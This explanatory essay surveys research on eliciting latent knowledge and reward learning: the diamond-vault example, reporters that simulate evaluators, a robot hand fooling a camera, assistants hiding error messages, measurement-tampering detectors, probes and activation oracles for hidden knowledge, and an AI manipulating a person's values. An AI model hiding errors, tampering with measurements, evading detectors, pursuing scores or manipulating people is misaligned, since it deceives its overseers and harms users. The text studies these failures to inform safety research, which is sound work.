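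Human mistakes would break the tie and make training favour the human simulator, which is the wrong result. Suppose people mislabel five of the 1,000 cases because the video would mislead any viewer. The human simulator predicts those labels too, so its total stays at about 10. The direct translator gives each wrong label a probability of only 0.01, so each one adds 4.6 and its total rises to about 33.

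The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way designers could try to favour the direct translator, which is to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. Suppose two worlds produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator can give different ones. But rewarding different answers doesn't ensure that the differences are about the diamond. A reporter could earn the reward by simulating a viewer and varying its answers with the voltage on some wire.

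Preferring the simpler reporter may not work either. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, which is complicated, but a direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the concepts differ enough, the dictionary could be longer than the model. Christiano and colleagues consider several proposals for favouring honest answers and find them all insufficient. They reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that a method could produce the human simulator, but not how often it would.

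### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the tie between the reporters into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. If *o* is what the system observes and P_A gives its own probabilities, then the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest when

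P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′.

One of their examples is a system that reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. If the system gives sunshine a probability of 0.7 and says "it was sunny" when the day was cloudy, its statement is honest but not truthful.

Designers don't observe the system's probabilities, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward answers they judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information gives truthful answers whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers might seem to be enough.

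It isn't enough if the people or programs that evaluate the answers can be wrong. If they make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible score under all conditions will say what the evaluator would accept, including the mistakes. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or faulty. A system trained on those labels could then predict what the engineer would say about a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineer to find.

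The second result shows only that training *may* go wrong, without giving a probability. A method that examines a system's internal states, or whose way of learning happens to favour honest systems, could avoid this failure. But Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it really is by assuming that people and the system use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Even a complete solution to the pointers problem would therefore not guarantee an honest reporter.

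### What people reward when they see only part

A simulated robot fooled a camera in this way in 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of short clips. The agents learned from these comparisons much as language models learn from people's choices between answers. The method needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time.

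Another robot, trained to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Trial and error will find whatever raises the ratings, so the robot didn't need a concept of deception to learn this. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This worked because the researchers could recognise the trick and make it visible to the people comparing clips, but no one could do that for a plan too complicated to follow.

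*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what this kind of training rewards when people see only part of what happens. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 5 to the user and a failed one 0. When the log shows no error, the user thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked, and so values the result at 0.8 × 5 = 4. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but having to read it lowers the value to the user by 0.5.

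| What the assistant does | True value | The user's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and prints a short log | 5 | 4 |
| Succeeds and prints a long log | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fails and shows the error | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and hides the error | 0 | 4 |

If the user's choices follow the formula for human feedback in the discussion of language models, they will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98 per cent. Training on those choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It also teaches the assistant to print the long log, although the user would be better off with the short one. Lang and colleagues call accepting a cost to look good overjustification. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, then whenever the behaviour that looks best to people is not the best,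 it involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A user who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled. An empty log from an assistant that always hides its errors proves nothing. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and ask instead whether designers could correct for what the user can't see. Suppose the designers know that the user gives an 80 per cent chance to success after a clean log. The user's choices then tell them that

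0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 4,

counting a visible failure as 0. Values of 5 and 0 fit this equation, but so do values of 4 and 4, on which a hidden failure is as good as a success. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases the feedback does settle the values, while in others the remaining ambiguity is large enough for the AI to do arbitrarily badly. Their experiments, which they present as a proof of concept, suggest that modelling what people cannot see can improve performance. But the correction depends on knowing what the user believes.

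METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in 2026 that models sometimes pursue a high score instead of the task itself. Trained systems therefore still show the same general pattern as the robot hand.

### Telling a real diamond from a fake reading

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault out of short computer programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond. A protector takes one to four actions, and then a robber takes three to five. The program then makes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printed list of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector alters the shininess and list readings, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so all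 three measurements come out positive.

The training set had 5,000 trusted programs, whose actions were so simple that the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Every measurement was positive in half of the untrusted programs. These included real cases, where the diamond was there (40 per cent of all untrusted programs), and fake ones, where it was missing (10 per cent). A detector had to tell these two groups apart without labelled examples of them. Its score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. For example, a detector that rates two real cases 0.9 and 0.6 and two fakes 0.7 and 0.2 gets three of the four comparisons right and scores 0.75.

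Most of the detectors used a small probe to read the internal states of a language model trained to predict the measurements. One probe learned to recognise when the measurements disagreed, since failed tampering often leaves them inconsistent. A second learned to separate trusted positive cases from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than real cases. For a third, the team removed from the internal states the information that best predicted a full set of positive measurements, so that the probe would have to use something else, such as information about the diamond. A fourth technique changed which examples the language model itself learned from.

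Roger and colleagues also made three datasets that don't involve vaults. The second column below shows how well a model could predict whether all the measurements would be positive, where guessing again scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | All four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive an auditor | 0.91 | The three probes beat the baselines, but stayed far from perfect |
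| Rewritten texts, where the measurements check for features such as joy | 0.75 | The first two probes beat the baselines |
| Programs that may pass their tests and still be wrong | 0.80 | Nothing clearly beat the baselines |

These results suggest that a model that predicts tampered measurements may carry usable information about the tampering. It is less clear how much of that information the techniques recovered. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues say in one place that the techniques came close to matching a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they did not. The last two datasets may be poor tests, because failed tampering leaves little evidence in them. More importantly, the researchers wrote the examples in advance, so no AI was learning to evade the detectors. An AI rewarded whenever a detector missed its tampering might learn to tamper in ways the detector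 could not recognise.

### Reading a model's internal states

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a language model's information about truth without any labelled answers. They gave the model a statement and its negation, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault". They then looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, made the following penalty small:

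(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving one half to both. A viewer's conclusions satisfy these conditions, just as the truth does, because a viewer who thinks the diamond is in the vault will also deny that it isn't. We therefore cannot tell from a low penalty whether the probe has found what the direct translator would use or what the human simulator would use.

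Later researchers trained models to conceal information and then tried to recover it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that declines to tell a user the user's gender, while its internal states show strong signals for "female". Reading these states to recover a secret relies on the idea that a model has to represent the secret in order to use it. Another technique in the study adds random noise to the internal states. Earlier work had found that this could make a model more likely to reveal what it was hiding.

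In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In one test, the other model had learned to play the game Taboo, guiding the user towards the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reported both the goal and the secret word. It could also recover biographical facts that further training had put into a model, even when the model's input text didn't contain them. The oracle's training had included no internal states from a model altered in this way.

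An oracle is more flexible than a probe, which can answer only the question it was trained on. But an oracle is also a reporter, and its designers can train and test it only on questions whose answers they know. The researchers knew the word was "tree" because they had chosen it, whereas nobody could check the oracle's answer about a perfect screen. *Activation Oracles* shows that training can generalise to some new kinds of question. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic expectations, though not about cases in which every human judge would be wrong.

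*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle might answer most questions about the vault well but still miss the screen.

The same paper describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, which use two models. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Designers can measure the reconstruction's accuracy without knowing what the state is about. But an accurate reconstruction shows only that the words carry the information, not that they have their ordinary meanings. If both models swapped the words "diamond" and "screen" throughout, as in Putnam's permutation, the reconstruction would be just as accurate. In practice, such a systematic swap is unlikely because both models start with a great deal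 of ordinary English.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model, during training, how good the oversight is. In the vault example, people who see only one camera's feed might label the diamond safe, while people who could walk into the room would label it missing. A model that sees both labels can learn how answers change as the evaluator gets better information. When people use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. Training with several levels of oversight should help, but the ideal evaluator is outside the range of the training data. A model that had only learned to imitate the best evaluator in that range would fit the data as well as one that had learned what an ideal evaluator would accept.

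### One choice and three sets of values

An honest reporter could tell the owner where the diamond is. An AI that acts on the owner's behalf also has to know what the owner wants, and one way to find out is to watch what the owner does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that very different values can likewise fit the same behaviour equally well. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which says how much the person values each option, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

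Suppose the owner locks the vault when they could have left it open. Three quite different owners would do the same.

| Owner | Value of locking | Value of leaving open | How they choose | What an AI that served their values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Keep the vault locked |
| Perfectly perverse, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Open it |
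| Indifferent, with constant reward | 0 | 0 | Locks vaults whatever the values are | Either |

Watching the owner for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know what the person would do in every situation, and the tie remains, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. An AI that knows nothing else about the owner therefore cannot avoid the risk of a serious mistake. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the one it did achieve. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the owner's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

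Demski cited this work for its claim that a preference for simple explanations doesn't break the tie. The explanation that the owner is perverse is barely longer than the explanation that the owner is rational, because it only reverses the sign of every value and makes the planner look for the lowest value instead of the highest.

The explanation that the owner is indifferent may even have an advantage, because it contains little beyond the information needed to generate the owner's behaviour, which any explanation must contain. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does takes 1,000 bits, and turning it into an indifferent planner takes ten more. Suppose also that an explanation that correctly separates the person's values from their mistakes takes 1,100 bits. On a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, the indifferent explanation starts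 out 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as probable as the correct one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is long because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation in terms of values and mistakes must include the strength of each such bias. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to write the programs. But the problem of the perverse owner doesn't depend on the conjecture. If reversing all the signs adds only a few bits in any reasonable language, simplicity can give only slight support to the right answer.

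### Assumptions that break the tie

Hardly anyone would suspect that the owner locks the vault because they want thieves to get in. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and that their judgements often match. They infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and could not have come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably on one's values.

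The most common assumption in machine learning is that people tend to choose what they value but make random errors. For the owner, this gives

P(lock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(lock) − R(open)])),

where β measures how reliably the owner picks the better option. With values of 1 and 0 and a β of 3, the owner locks the vault about 95 per cent of the time. Reversing both values and using a β of −3 gives exactly the same result, and a β of 0 describes someone whose values make no difference to their choice. To exclude the perverse owner, designers only have to assume that β is positive. That is a modest assumption about people, but it treats all errors as random. If someone forgets to lock the vault every time they are in a hurry, the formula may lead an AI to conclude that in those moments they want it open.

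Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with an excellent hand, though Bob is playing with great confidence. She may want to win Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she judges her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when that chance is high or when it is low.

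However, this requires knowing that a certain state in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the symbol grounding problem, in a brain instead of a computer. Looking inside her brain can replace an assumption about how rational she is, but only if we assume something about what her internal states refer to.

People may inherit some of the assumptions they use to interpret one another, as chicks seem to inherit expectations about hidden objects. Engineers can write similar assumptions into a machine, or a machine may pick them up from human writing. Novels, diaries and court reports are full of remarks such as "she forgot" and "he did it out of spite", which separate what people wanted from what they did. Writing is also behaviour, so the same texts could have been written by people who always said the opposite of what they wanted. If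 we assume that people are mostly sincere about what they want, we can rule this out, and a vast amount of text becomes informative about human values.

### Values that explain other values

Even with the right assumptions, an AI will see people make only a small share of the choices that would reveal what they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Few people have had the chance to show this preference, yet he is confident that the French president's cousin has it. He infers it from other things almost everyone values, such as health.

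De Font-Reaulx argues that many human values have this structure, in which people value one thing because they expect it to bring about another. If *r(o)* is how much someone values an outcome *o* for its own sake, its total value to them is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its expected effects on other things they value.

Suppose Miriam counts having flu as −100 and avoiding it as 0. She thinks vaccination would reduce her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. Vaccination then has a value of −5 − (−15) = 10 for her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she were already immune, its value would be 0. An AI that records only how much Miriam values each outcome would miss that the value of vaccination depends on her risk of flu, and might conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding.

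The same formula can explain why the owner of the vault has no use for a fake image. The owner likes to see the diamond on camera because the image is a sign that the diamond is in the vault. De Font-Reaulx notes that, in a full version of the formula, an outcome's effects are those it would have if someone brought it about directly. Making the camera show a diamond has no effect on whether the vault contains one, so the image has only the value that the owner gives it for its own sake, which is probably close to nothing.

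What people say may be especially useful here, because they often give reasons. Someone who sees the owner check the camera every evening can't tell whether the owner enjoys the picture or is worried about thieves, but the owner can say which. Knowing people's reasons doesn't settle every case. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health. The AI might understand both the preference and the mistake, and still need a principle for deciding which to act on.

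### Treating approval as evidence

Designers could have the AI treat people's approval as evidence of what they value, as in Everitt and Hutter's work, rather than as the definition of success. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of one half that the owner values having the diamond in the vault and one half that the owner values the camera image. The owner approves 95 per cent of the time when the camera shows a diamond, whichever hypothesis is true, so approval alone leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

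Then the owner says that a fake image would be useless to them. Suppose the chance of hearing this is 0.6 if they value the diamond and 0.02 if they value the image. The odds that they value the diamond become 30 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. The AI can now either guard the diamond, which succeeds seven times in ten, or install a perfect screen, which always works. If guarding fails, the camera shows an empty stand.

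| Plan | Expected score if approval is the goal | Expected score if approval is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Install the screen | 1 | 0.03 |

An AI that aims at approval installs the screen, while one that treats approval as evidence guards the diamond, because it knows the owner would approve of the screen only by mistake. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same idea to reward functions. A reward function is good evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, but weaker evidence about situations they had not considered.

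This is an improvement, but it depends on an accurate model of how the owner's approval and remarks relate to the owner's values. The figures of 0.6 and 0.02 are based on the assumption that the owner is sincere and understands the question. If the AI instead assumed that the owner always knew what was in the vault, it would treat approval of a fake as evidence that the owner liked fakes.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

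De Font-Reaulx assumes, for the sake of his argument, that the AI already aims to satisfy the values it infers. But as Wentworth's critic pointed out, understanding a goal is different from having it, and an AI that seeks approval could use what it knows about the owner to decide what to conceal. A test in which a model explains why hiding an error message is wrong measures its knowledge, and is weak evidence of what it will do when hiding the message would raise its score. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, a method that selects only for capability may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong one afterwards.

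An AI that does aim to satisfy people's values may still have a reason to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can manipulate someone into wanting something easy to provide. Suppose the person now gets a value of 5 from painting. The AI could make them crave counting pebbles, which would be worth 100 if the craving were a genuine value, and would reduce what they got from painting to 4. If the AI gives a probability of only 0.05 to the craving's being genuine, manipulation still has an expected value of

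0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 = 8.8,

which is more than 5. By the person's original values, the manipulated behaviour is a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann propose using such losses to detect manipulation. But their measure also counts ordinary human irrationality as a loss, so it could favour an AI that took over a person's decisions in order to correct their mistakes. They note that their formal account doesn't yet include self-determination, which is what most people would want to protect in such a case.
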